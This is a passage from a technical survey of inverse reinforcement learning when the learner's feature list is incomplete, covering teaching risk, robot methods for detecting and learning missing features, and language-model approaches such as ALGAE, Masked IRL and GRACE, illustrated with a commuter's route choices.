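where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. This goes to zero with the risk. For the commuter, the weights used in the proof value the main road and the bridge equally, at 0.71 each. Route 3 then looks better than routes 1 and 2 by 0.71, well within the limit of 2.45.

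### Choosing which feature to teach

Demonstrations alone can't guarantee good performance when the risk is high, so Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features. For a human learner, this could mean pointing out something the learner had ignored, and for a self-driving car it could mean installing a sensor. They limit the teacher to a fixed list of teachable features, because a teacher who could add any feature could add the true reward itself and reduce the risk to zero.

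In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher calculates how much risk would remain after adding each feature on the list, and teaches the one that would leave the least. The learner then trains a new policy, for example with the 2004 projection method. For the commuter, teaching "passes the school" removes all the risk in one round. A sensor that reported the sum of the bridge and school features would work just as well, because the learner could subtract the bridge feature.

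Haug and colleagues tested these ideas on 20 by 20 grids divided into blocks of 2 by 2 cells, with one feature per block and random reward weights. First, they gave learners random views with between 1 and 100 dimensions, using five views for each number of dimensions. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports the theory. But many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, so Haug and colleagues call the bound in Theorem 1 overly conservative. High risk did less harm when later rewards counted for more, because the learner then only had to find some rewarding block, perhaps a distant one, rather than recognise those nearby.

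Another test used a smaller grid where a few blocks had large rewards or penalties and the rest had almost none. Over 100 runs, TRGREEDY usually taught one of the two high-reward blocks or one of the two obstacles first.

The main comparison averaged results over 100 random grids, with 70 teachable features and γ = 0.9. TRGREEDY performed significantly better than a teacher who picked features at random. A third teacher, PERFGREEDY, did slightly better than TRGREEDY. It simulates the learner's training with each remaining feature and picks the feature that gives the best policy. Choosing ten features this way takes 70 + 69 + … + 61 = 655 simulated training runs, whereas TRGREEDY needs none.

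PERFGREEDY's teacher must also know which algorithm the learner uses. Even a different starting policy can make the teacher's simulation of the learner inaccurate, as the projection method's lucky and unlucky starts on the four routes showed.

TRGREEDY avoids this problem by ignoring behaviour, so it can teach the wrong feature. Suppose that all four routes begin at the same toll booth, which the driver dislikes even more than the school, and that the learner can see neither. The toll booth has the larger weight, so TRGREEDY teaches it first. That can't improve the learner's policy, because no route avoids the toll.

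### What the teacher has to know

To calculate the teaching risk, the teacher needs both the true weights and the learner's view. Later work has relaxed the second requirement. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a simulated teacher is unsure which of d features, if any, the learner lacks, so it considers d + 1 possible learners, one with all the features and d that each lack a different one. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) studies learners with their own preferences or physical constraints, and reports significant gains when the teacher accounts for these, including when the teacher doesn't know them at first.

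The first requirement is harder to relax. A driver who can't put numbers on the trade-offs can't calculate ρ either. The teaching risk is therefore more useful for explaining how a missing feature causes harm than for measuring that harm in practice.

The mismatch also has to be linear. No matrix can describe a sensor that only reports whether traffic is above some threshold, and Haug and colleagues left nonlinear settings to future work. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests one nonlinear gap, in which the true reward contains products of two state variables but the IRL model has only the square of each. The researchers acknowledge that in continuous problems "the recovered reward is only as good as the chosen basis". Their method still beat a baseline when they instead added two or five product features that the true reward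 didn't need.

### More data does not close the gap

Two later papers on misspecified IRL still assume that the learner's candidate rewards include the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies learners with a wrong model of how the expert's behaviour follows from the reward. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't reproduce the expert's policy.

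*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) drops this assumption for methods based on maximum causal entropy with linear rewards. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's paths and the learner's with two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second is proportional to the divergence that remains under the best reward the learner can express, so more data doesn't reduce it. For the commuter with two features, the learner splits evenly over the four routes, which leaves a divergence of 0.37 whether it has seen 20 trips or 20 million.

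If the true reward is in the learner's class, matching feature expectations limits the loss directly. Otherwise, the guarantee depends on how closely the two sets of paths agree, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that it may be vacuous if the learner can't approximate the expert's behaviour. It does work for the four routes. The driver and the learner agree on 60% of trips, and the rewards of any two routes differ by at most 2.20, so the learner can lose at most 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.88 per trip. This limit again equals the actual loss, and calculating it requires only the range of the rewards, not the name or weight of the missing feature. On a real road network, though, few trips repeat exactly, so estimating how often the driver takes each route is much harder.

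There are also lower bounds on the loss of any learner. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that observe noisy rewards directly, which is easier than inferring rewards from behaviour. Let ε be the average squared error of the best reward function in the learner's class, and let C measure how poorly the data cover the actions a good policy would take. For every learner, the paper constructs a problem in which the learner's expected loss is at least √(Cε)/48, plus a term that shrinks with more data. This is a worst case, and the constructed problem can change with the size of the dataset, so the result doesn't mean that every incomplete feature list causes such a loss.

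They also show how a missing feature can reverse a preference. In commuting terms, suppose every trip earns 0.75 more on dry days, and route A earns 0.125 more than route B in any weather. The driver takes A on a quarter of dry days and three quarters of wet ones. A learner without weather as a feature then finds an average reward of about 0.31 for A and 0.56 for B, so it prefers B, the worse route. Comparing the routes only within the same day's weather removes the error, because the weather affects both equally. This would not help with the school, which affects only one route.

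All these losses are limited when the set of possible outcomes is limited. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give necessary and sufficient conditions under which continually optimising a reward that omits some of the attributes a person cares about drives that person's utility arbitrarily low. As a remedy, they suggest letting the person revise the reward over time. Feature matching is less exposed to this problem than Syed and Schapire's game because it stops at the expert's level on each listed feature instead of pushing as far as possible.

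### When the expert has information that the data lack

A feature can also be missing because nobody recorded it. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, assume the designer can draw a causal diagram showing which variables influence which, including the unrecorded ones. They give a complete test for whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough to imitate the expert. Such a diagram may be easier to supply than the true weights. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, extend this approach to longer tasks. In their tests, every method that ignored the causal structure failed to learn meaningful behaviour.

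Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how much is missing. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are right and look for the smallest change to the reward that would make the doctors' choices look optimal.

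The method first fits one reward to all the recorded data and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment for each patient or trip and penalizes the size of the adjustments. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 or 1.1 when the expert used one hidden yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 with two. In a simulation of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

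On real intensive-care records, the adjustment was 13.66 when the learner was given only the time, and 5.63 when it was given all the recorded features. With all the features, the adjustments also raised the share of clinicians' actions the model matched from 63% to 89%. That increase is weak evidence by itself, because the method fits the adjustments to the same actions it is meant to explain. The size of the adjustments is more persuasive evidence, because it rose with the amount of hidden information and barely changed when features with little predictive value were added.

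But the method detects information that varies from one episode to the next. Applied to the commuter, it would probably attribute the daily switching between routes 1 and 2 to something unrecorded, such as traffic. It would be less likely to detect the school, which the driver avoids on almost every trip. An engineer also can't work out which feature to add from the size of an adjustment.

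## 2018 to 2026: Robots that ask people about features

Unlike software that learns from old taxi or hospital records, a robot arm that works beside a person can ask them for more information, but only if it can detect when its feature list fails to explain what they are doing. In 2018, researchers at Berkeley proposed a test for this that applies when people correct a robot by pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to full demonstrations.

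### Confidence as a second unknown

The test adds one number, β, to the maximum-entropy model:

P(ζ | w, β) = exp(β w·f(ζ)) / Z(w, β).

With β = 0, every path is equally likely, so the person appears to act at random. With a very large β, the person almost always takes the best path under the weights w. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer β, which they call situational confidence, together with the weights. As in Bayesian IRL, the robot starts with a belief and updates it after each demonstration, but here the belief covers every combination of w and β.

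If some weights w explain the demonstration well, the robot's belief concentrates on them and on a high β. If none do, the best explanation is that the person is acting almost at random, so the belief shifts to low values of β for all weights. The robot signals a problem when the most probable β is below a set threshold for every w.

The weight vector must have a fixed length, here 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave every probability the same. This makes β equal to the length of the weight vector in the ordinary maximum-entropy method, so we can get it from the fits for the four routes. For the driver, β is 5.38 with the school on the list of features and 0 without it.

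The next table gives the best-fitting β for four commuters when the robot knows only about the main road and the bridge.

| Commuter | Best-fitting β | Does the list lack a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver (45%, 45%, 5% and 5%) | 0 | yes |
| Picks any of the four routes at random | 0 | no |
| Avoids the school, otherwise picks at random | 0.98 | yes |
| Has the driver's preferences but always takes route 1 | no upper limit | yes |

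The flag is correct for the driver but a false alarm for the commuter who picks at random, whose average use of the main road and the bridge is the same. The third commuter splits the trips evenly between routes 1, 2 and 4, which looks like a mild dislike of both the main road and the bridge. The fourth commuter looks like someone who loves the main road and hates the bridge, and the robot would infer this with very high confidence.

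When β is low, the robot should either stop and ask for clarification or disregard the input and carry on, depending on the job. The Bayesian update disregards the input automatically. When β is 0, every set of weights gives the demonstration the same probability, so the robot's belief about the weights doesn't change.

### Twelve people carry a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model used three features, which were the efficiency of the motion and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers considered only 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories.

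In one task, the participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from each of 10 of the 12 demonstrations on its own. In the other two, the cup passed too close to the laptop. When the robot used all 12 together, it still inferred the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1 instead of 100.

Next, the participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. The robot's belief was concentrated at the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over all the weights. This pattern was clearer with twelve demonstrations than with one.

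The result was different when the person was in another position. Some participants kept the robot away from the laptop as well as from themselves, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that the participant was protecting the laptop. Others took a direct path that ignored the laptop, which led to low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence was low overall, but it still favoured the laptop as the explanation.

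Even a listed feature can fail to match what people mean by it. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it along the whole path, so the best trajectory drops straight to the table and then slides along just above it. Most participants instead lowered the cup gradually. One of these demonstrations wasn't enough to single out a set of weights, but all 12 together identified the right one.

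### Corrections by pushing the arm

A robot that someone is pushing has to respond in close to real time, which is too fast for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose someone pushes diagonally with a force of 5, when a force of 3 straight down would have brought the cup just as close to the table. The difference in the formula is 5² − 3² = 16. With a force of 3.1, the difference would have been 3.1² − 3² = 0.61, and β would have been 26 times as high. The extra effort in the diagonal push suggests that the person was trying to change something other than the listed features.

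The robot then uses examples recorded from 12 more people to convert β into a probability p that its features explain the push. It normally changes the weights in proportion to the change in features that the push caused. Here it multiplies that update by p, so the weights stay the same when p is 0. The scaling matters because even a push meant to correct a missing feature tends to change the features the robot already has. Someone who tilts the cup upright may also lift it slightly, and a robot that learns from every push would infer that the person wants the cup higher.

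In the main user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When it lacked the feature, estimating β brought its trajectory significantly closer to the intended one than using a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two versions performed about equally (p = 0.9991).

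Participants noticed that the cautious robot made fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is reasonable, because a robot doesn't learn to hold a cup upright by ignoring a correction.

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that the robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise when some listed feature explains the input fairly well, as the laptop did. A longer or more flexible feature list makes this more likely because it allows more wrong explanations. They suggest collecting more input, and more varied input, until no single wrong explanation fits all of it. They also acknowledge that a low β can come from a wrong model of the person. If people don't choose paths in proportion to exp(reward), the robot may be unable to explain their behaviour even when its features are complete.

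### Teaching one feature at a time

A robot that detects a missing feature still doesn't know what the feature is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for data about that feature alone. It could instead ask for more demonstrations and train a neural network on them, as deep IRL does, but each demonstration reflects everything the person cares about at once.

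A feature trace is a sequence of states that runs from one where a feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, for example, a person places the cup in the robot's grip directly above the laptop and then moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The person doesn't have to put a number on any state, only to keep moving in the direction that weakens the feature.

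A network φ learns the feature from the order of the states. For two states s and s′, the model of the person's ordering is

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training makes this probability high whenever s comes before s′ in a trace. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, which form 741 pairs, so ten traces supply about 7,400 comparisons. These comparisons order the states within each trace but don't relate one trace to another. Training therefore also pushes the probability towards 50% for any two starting states and for any two final states, so that all traces begin at about the same high value and end at about the same low one.

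The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of 0. It then updates the weights using the correction it couldn't explain before.

For a commuter, a trace might start outside the school and lead away from it until the commuter no longer minds how close it is. If the network's inputs include the distance to the nearest school, the new feature would also apply to other schools. In the robot experiments, the network reproduced a laptop feature well when the laptop was in positions that were not in the training data.

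The researchers taught six features, and ten traces were enough to recover the shape of most of them. The hardest one penalised passing between two objects, and the network learned only its general outline. Training was "surprisingly difficult" when the input included both positions and orientations, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave each network only the positions or only the orientations, so a person still had to do a small amount of feature design.

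The comparison with deep IRL used three tasks. In each, the robot had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. The deep IRL network received the same two features and learned from demonstrations that averaged 61 states, longer than the traces. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, feature-expansive learning produced a reward closer to the true one. Its error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while deep IRL's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. The advantage comes partly from the person, who has worked out which feature is missing and demonstrates only that feature.

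Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. The features they taught were much closer to the expert-taught ones than to untrained networks. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than deep IRL's, even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. But all the participants had a technical background, the researchers told them which feature to teach, and experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. A person who only feels that something is wrong may not know what to demonstrate, and Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way.

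Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, used no initial list of features. A person teaches the robot every feature, one at a time, and then gives a few demonstrations from which the maximum-entropy method learns the weights. This version usually beat deep IRL, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

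A robot can also do without a feature list by learning more from the usual kinds of input. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score a person's demonstrations and corrections higher than slightly distorted copies of them. The person can also rank the robot's own attempts. After two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings from a simulated person, the robot performed about as well as one that had all the relevant features from the start. However, each of the two tasks depended on a single distance, either from the table or from the laptop.

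### On the list but not in the demonstrations

Even when a robot's list of features is complete, demonstrations may not show how much a person cares about each one. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot has a feature for that distance, but it can't infer whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

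The laptop feature is underspecified, which means the robot needs only more information about its weight and can ask about it by name. In the earlier experiments, the distance to the person's body was missing, so the robot needed a new measurement.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem by giving each feature its own β:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(ζ) + β₂w₂f₂(ζ) + … + β_k w_k f_k(ζ)).

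Now β_i measures how much attention the person paid to feature i. The demonstrations depend only on the product β_i w_i. If the product is zero, the person may be indifferent to the laptop (w_i = 0), or may care a great deal about it but not have been paying attention (β_i = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which is true.

Ambiguity-sensitive querying looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next. If someone consistently keeps a cup upright, its angle will be nearly the same every time. Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it. The robot compares the observed variances with both patterns and infers which set of features the person most probably neglected. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features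 to 256 with eight, so a language model first removes features irrelevant to the task.

For example, the robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, but for the laptop feature it gives the original ones a low β and the new ones a high β. For the other features, it does the reverse.

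A feature can have high variance even when the person is paying attention to it, as the commuter shows. Suppose the list includes the school. Over the 20 trips, the school feature has a variance of only 0.05, while the main road and the bridge each have about 0.26, the maximum for a yes-or-no feature. A robot would probably ask about the main road and the bridge, and it would ask the same two questions if the school were not on the list. But the driver likes both, and alternates between them only to avoid the school. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variances of different features as independent, although features are often correlated.

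### A small gain from naming the feature

In simulation, the method recovered the true reward faster than asking for demonstrations of randomly chosen features. The simulated people gave ten initial demonstrations that neglected one of four features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The benefit depended on which feature they neglected. When it was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because trajectories that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height too.

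Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. They told them all to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Each participant gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for them. In another, it first acted out what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

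| Before the extra demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Robot acts out what it has learned | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The differences between the last row and the other two are statistically significant but small. The scale runs from the worst available trajectory to the best. Naming the feature improved the robot's behaviour by about 2% of that range, and the gap between the conditions is about 4%.

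Most of that gap depends on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The robot gave the new demonstrations a high β for a feature only if it had named that feature, because otherwise it had no reason to assume that people were attending to it. When the researchers applied this weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, no better than the other conditions. So there is little evidence that people gave better demonstrations after hearing the explanation, but knowing what people were focusing on helped the robot use their demonstrations.

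The explanation led people to control the unnamed features less tightly and, by their own account, to concentrate on the named one. People who instead watched the robot act out its plan often misidentified the problem. But those given the explanation understood the request in two ways. Some tried to keep the mug as far from the laptop as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the mug closer to the laptop than before. The two groups' demonstrations shifted the learned weight in opposite directions.

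The study also didn't test the variance method, because the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. Explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's plan, and two preferred the plain request.

### Asking for a choice instead

Asking for more demonstrations leaves the work of conveying the feature to someone who has already had trouble with it. In October 2026, the same researchers, Merker, Walker and Bobu, proposed showing the person two trajectories and asking which is better. Their paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, uses the diagnosis of underspecified features to choose the pairs.

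The robot first summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a Gaussian distribution over the weights, then edits it. For well-specified features, it keeps the estimates from the demonstrations. For underspecified features, it discards the estimates and treats all weights as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it concentrates the distribution near zero. The robot starts asking questions with this edited distribution, called an informed prior, as its belief.

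The robot chooses the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, averaged over the possible answers. If half of the plausible weights strongly favour trajectory A and half strongly favour B, the person's answer rules out nearly half of them. If all the plausible weights favour A, the robot can predict the answer and learns almost nothing. The informed prior leaves only the weights of the underspecified features in serious doubt, so the robot tends to pick pairs of trajectories that differ on those features.

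Without this editing, the robot starts with what it inferred from the demonstrations about the neglected features, and it uses its early questions to correct those inferences. In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop, the informed prior gave rewards that averaged 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

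If the robot wrongly classifies a feature as underspecified, the editing throws away a good estimate, and the robot has to learn it again from the answers.

When only one feature was underspecified, rewards learned by telling simulated people to focus on a single feature improved over the first few questions and then got worse. They compared the trajectories only on the named feature, so their answers contained no information about how to trade it off against the others. As the robot became surer of that feature's weight, the limit on the weight vector's length shrank the other weights. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot learns, but have not tested this yet.

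In a study of 12 people, each participant answered ten questions per task under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without an explanation naming the feature. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly.

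This is stronger evidence than the May study's, but the conditions were favourable. The robot received the correct classification of every feature, so the study did not test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. The initial demonstrations came from simulated demonstrators. The participants had heard the four goals and seen three ideal trajectories, so they were judging against a standard the researchers had set.

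Choosing between trajectories was physically much easier than guiding the arm. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8 on the same scale, compared with 31.7 for those in the May study who gave demonstrations after an explanation. Overall workload was 17.4, compared with 24.2 in the May group, but with only 12 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

Both 2026 methods assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. A robot using either method could ask the commuter about the school only if "passes a school" were already on that list. The language model in these experiments selected which listed features to treat as relevant but could not add any.

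## 2024 to 2026: Language models choose features or write the reward as code

Before Merker and colleagues used a language model to filter a designer's list of features, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, had already let one add to such a list. Their method, ALGAE, starts with an incomplete list and repeats four steps:

1. Fit weights for the current features with the maximum-entropy method, and plan the best trajectory for those weights.
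2. Show a language model this trajectory, a human demonstration and a description of the task and surroundings. Ask for one new feature that explains what the human did better.
3. Ask the language model for code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.
4. Refit the weights and plan again. Stop if the new trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

Suppose the learner takes route 3, the driver takes route 1, and the map marks schools. Unlike the driver, the learner crosses the bridge and passes the school. The bridge is already on the list, so the language model would probably name the school. That answer would rely on general knowledge about why drivers avoid schools, because the 20 trips can't distinguish the school from the combination of the main road and the bridge. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's prior matches what the person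 wants.

In one test, a simulated robot arm carried coffee past a laptop, and the researchers then moved the laptop. On a scale from 0 (the worst trajectory) to 1 (the best), ALGAE scored 0.93. A language model that wrote the features and weights without seeing a demonstration scored 0.61, and a reward learned directly from the raw state scored 0.38, no better than chance. But when the arm had to stay away from a person, ALGAE and the language model alone both scored 0.53. On a real four-legged robot, with three demonstrations per task, ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation. The language model alone tended to add a feature for every object in a cluttered room.

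The designer no longer has to list the features, but must still record what they depend on. For the arm, each state had 97 numbers giving the positions and orientations of its joints and the positions of the laptop and the person. The instructions to the language model also suggested considering the arm's position and orientation. The stopping test in simulation compared trajectories on the true features, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a person could judge the trajectories instead.

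*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relies on comments from a person watching the robot, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", to revise the list of features. A language model adds a feature if the list doesn't cover the complaint, broadens features that are too narrow, and removes irrelevant ones. Demonstrations then set the feature weights. In the paper's grid tests, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the list only lacked a feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening, because ALGAE can only add features.

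Broadening could turn a complaint about one school into a feature for all schools. This is possible only if someone has labelled the objects on the map with text descriptions, and if the person notices the problem and describes it.

### Learning what to ignore

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, November 2025) starts with a fixed list of numbers describing the state and uses language to decide which of them the reward may depend on. In the paper, a robot arm learns to hand over a coffee mug. The state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

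A neural network computes the reward from these numbers and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". With few demonstrations, it can easily learn coincidences, such as a tendency for good trajectories to pass near the person. To prevent this, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, then marks each number j as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). Training minimises

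L_IRL + λ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

L_IRL is the negative log likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise added to its j-th number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor 1 − m_j is zero when that number is relevant, so the reward can depend on it freely, and the penalty counts only the changes in reward caused by noise in irrelevant numbers.

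When the reward is a weighted sum of features, noise of size ε in feature j changes the reward by w_j ε. The penalty is therefore proportional to the absolute value of the weight. Ziebart and colleagues also used such a penalty for small samples, but this one applies only to features that the language model considers irrelevant.

This can go wrong when an instruction is incomplete. Suppose the state includes the main road, the bridge and the school, and the driver says only "avoid the school". The language model would mark the main road and the bridge as irrelevant, and a strong penalty would push their weights to zero. The best fit using only the school gives it a weight of −1.85 and predicts route 4 on 32% of trips, although the driver takes that route on 5%. The simulated experiments avoided this problem because the researchers generated the instructions from the features in the true reward.

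Those experiments used five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each could have a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one with all zeros. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others. They then tested it on pairs of new trajectories, with the objects in new places. Their "win rate" is how often the network ranked the trajectory with the higher true reward first.

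In the reported experiments, Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier language-conditioned methods while using up to 4.7 times less data. The abstract gives 4.7 as a maximum, but the results section gives it as an average. The main comparison was with the same network trained without the masking penalty. No method in the comparison received the five true features, so the results don't show how Masked IRL compares with the classic method when the designer's list of features is right.

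A simpler alternative deletes the irrelevant numbers from the network's input. It needed up to 33% more data than Masked IRL, and it did poorly when a language model chose what to delete. The network cannot use a number that was deleted by mistake, whereas Masked IRL only penalizes the use of that number, so strong evidence from demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

When instructions were clear, the language model kept every relevant number, and 79% of the numbers it marked as relevant were. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", that share fell to 53%. A second language model clarified the vague instructions by comparing each demonstration with the shortest path, much as ALGAE does, and the share rose to 71%. The second model found the right meaning 76.4% of the time, but the researchers trained the reward on the most accurate of five attempts.

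Masked IRL was also tested on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. The gap in performance between the trajectories it chose and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than the unmasked network's gap. With perfect masks, the gap was 59.4% smaller, so the language model's mistakes noticeably reduced the improvement.

### Rewards written as programs

A language model can also write the whole reward function. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, in which a language model reads a simulator's source code and a task description, writes a reward program, and revises it using training statistics. Its programs outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But Eureka scores its drafts with the true reward, which an IRL method doesn't have.

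Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use demonstrations instead. Their method, developed at Apple, has three phases:

1. A language model examines states from expert trajectories and from random behaviour, and writes a set of Python programs that should give the expert states higher rewards.
2. An evolutionary search improves the programs. The language model sees a program's code, some states it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats.
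3. An agent trains on the best program's reward. Its trajectories join the non-expert examples, and the search can start again.

The search scores a program r by its fitness,

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes the recorded action. This is a form of the classifier that Justin Fu and colleagues used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in 2018. Their neural network could improve by gradient ascent, but a program's text can't change by small amounts, so GRACE needs an evolutionary search. (Neither term of the formula can be above zero, so the fitness of 1.0 that the paper reports for its best programs must be a separate measure of accuracy.)

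A program can express more than a weighted sum. For the commuter, it could return 1 for any route that uses either the main road or the bridge but not both, and 0 otherwise. Like FIRL's tree, this program would fail in a town where the school is somewhere else.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table gives returns under the true reward, averaged over five runs. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method.

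| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE beat GAIL trained on 10 trajectories for every robot, and GAIL trained on 200 for the first three. The Walker result is uncertain because GRACE's runs had a standard deviation of almost 600. On Humanoid, GRACE trailed both methods trained on 200 trajectories by about 600 points or more. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about the long lists of numbers that describe such a complicated body.

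GRACE also needs a lot of computation. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per robot, and the agent's new trajectories extended the data ten times. This is worthwhile when demonstrations are hard to collect and a simulator is available. It would be harder to justify for taxi routes, which GPS units record by the thousand.

Reading a reward program doesn't always reveal what the expert wants. According to a comment in the program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first two numbers in the state should earn a bonus when they are negative, because they usually are in the expert's data. But the code lowers the reward by twice each number's absolute value, even when the number is negative. A person can spot this mismatch by reading the program, but even the intended rule describes what successful hopping tends to look like in the data, not the robot's goal.

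### Eight demonstrations against two thousand

The programs are easier to interpret in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE matched or beat GAIL on all 20 levels, using eight expert trajectories per task while GAIL received 2,000. The table gives success rates for some of these levels.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
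|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

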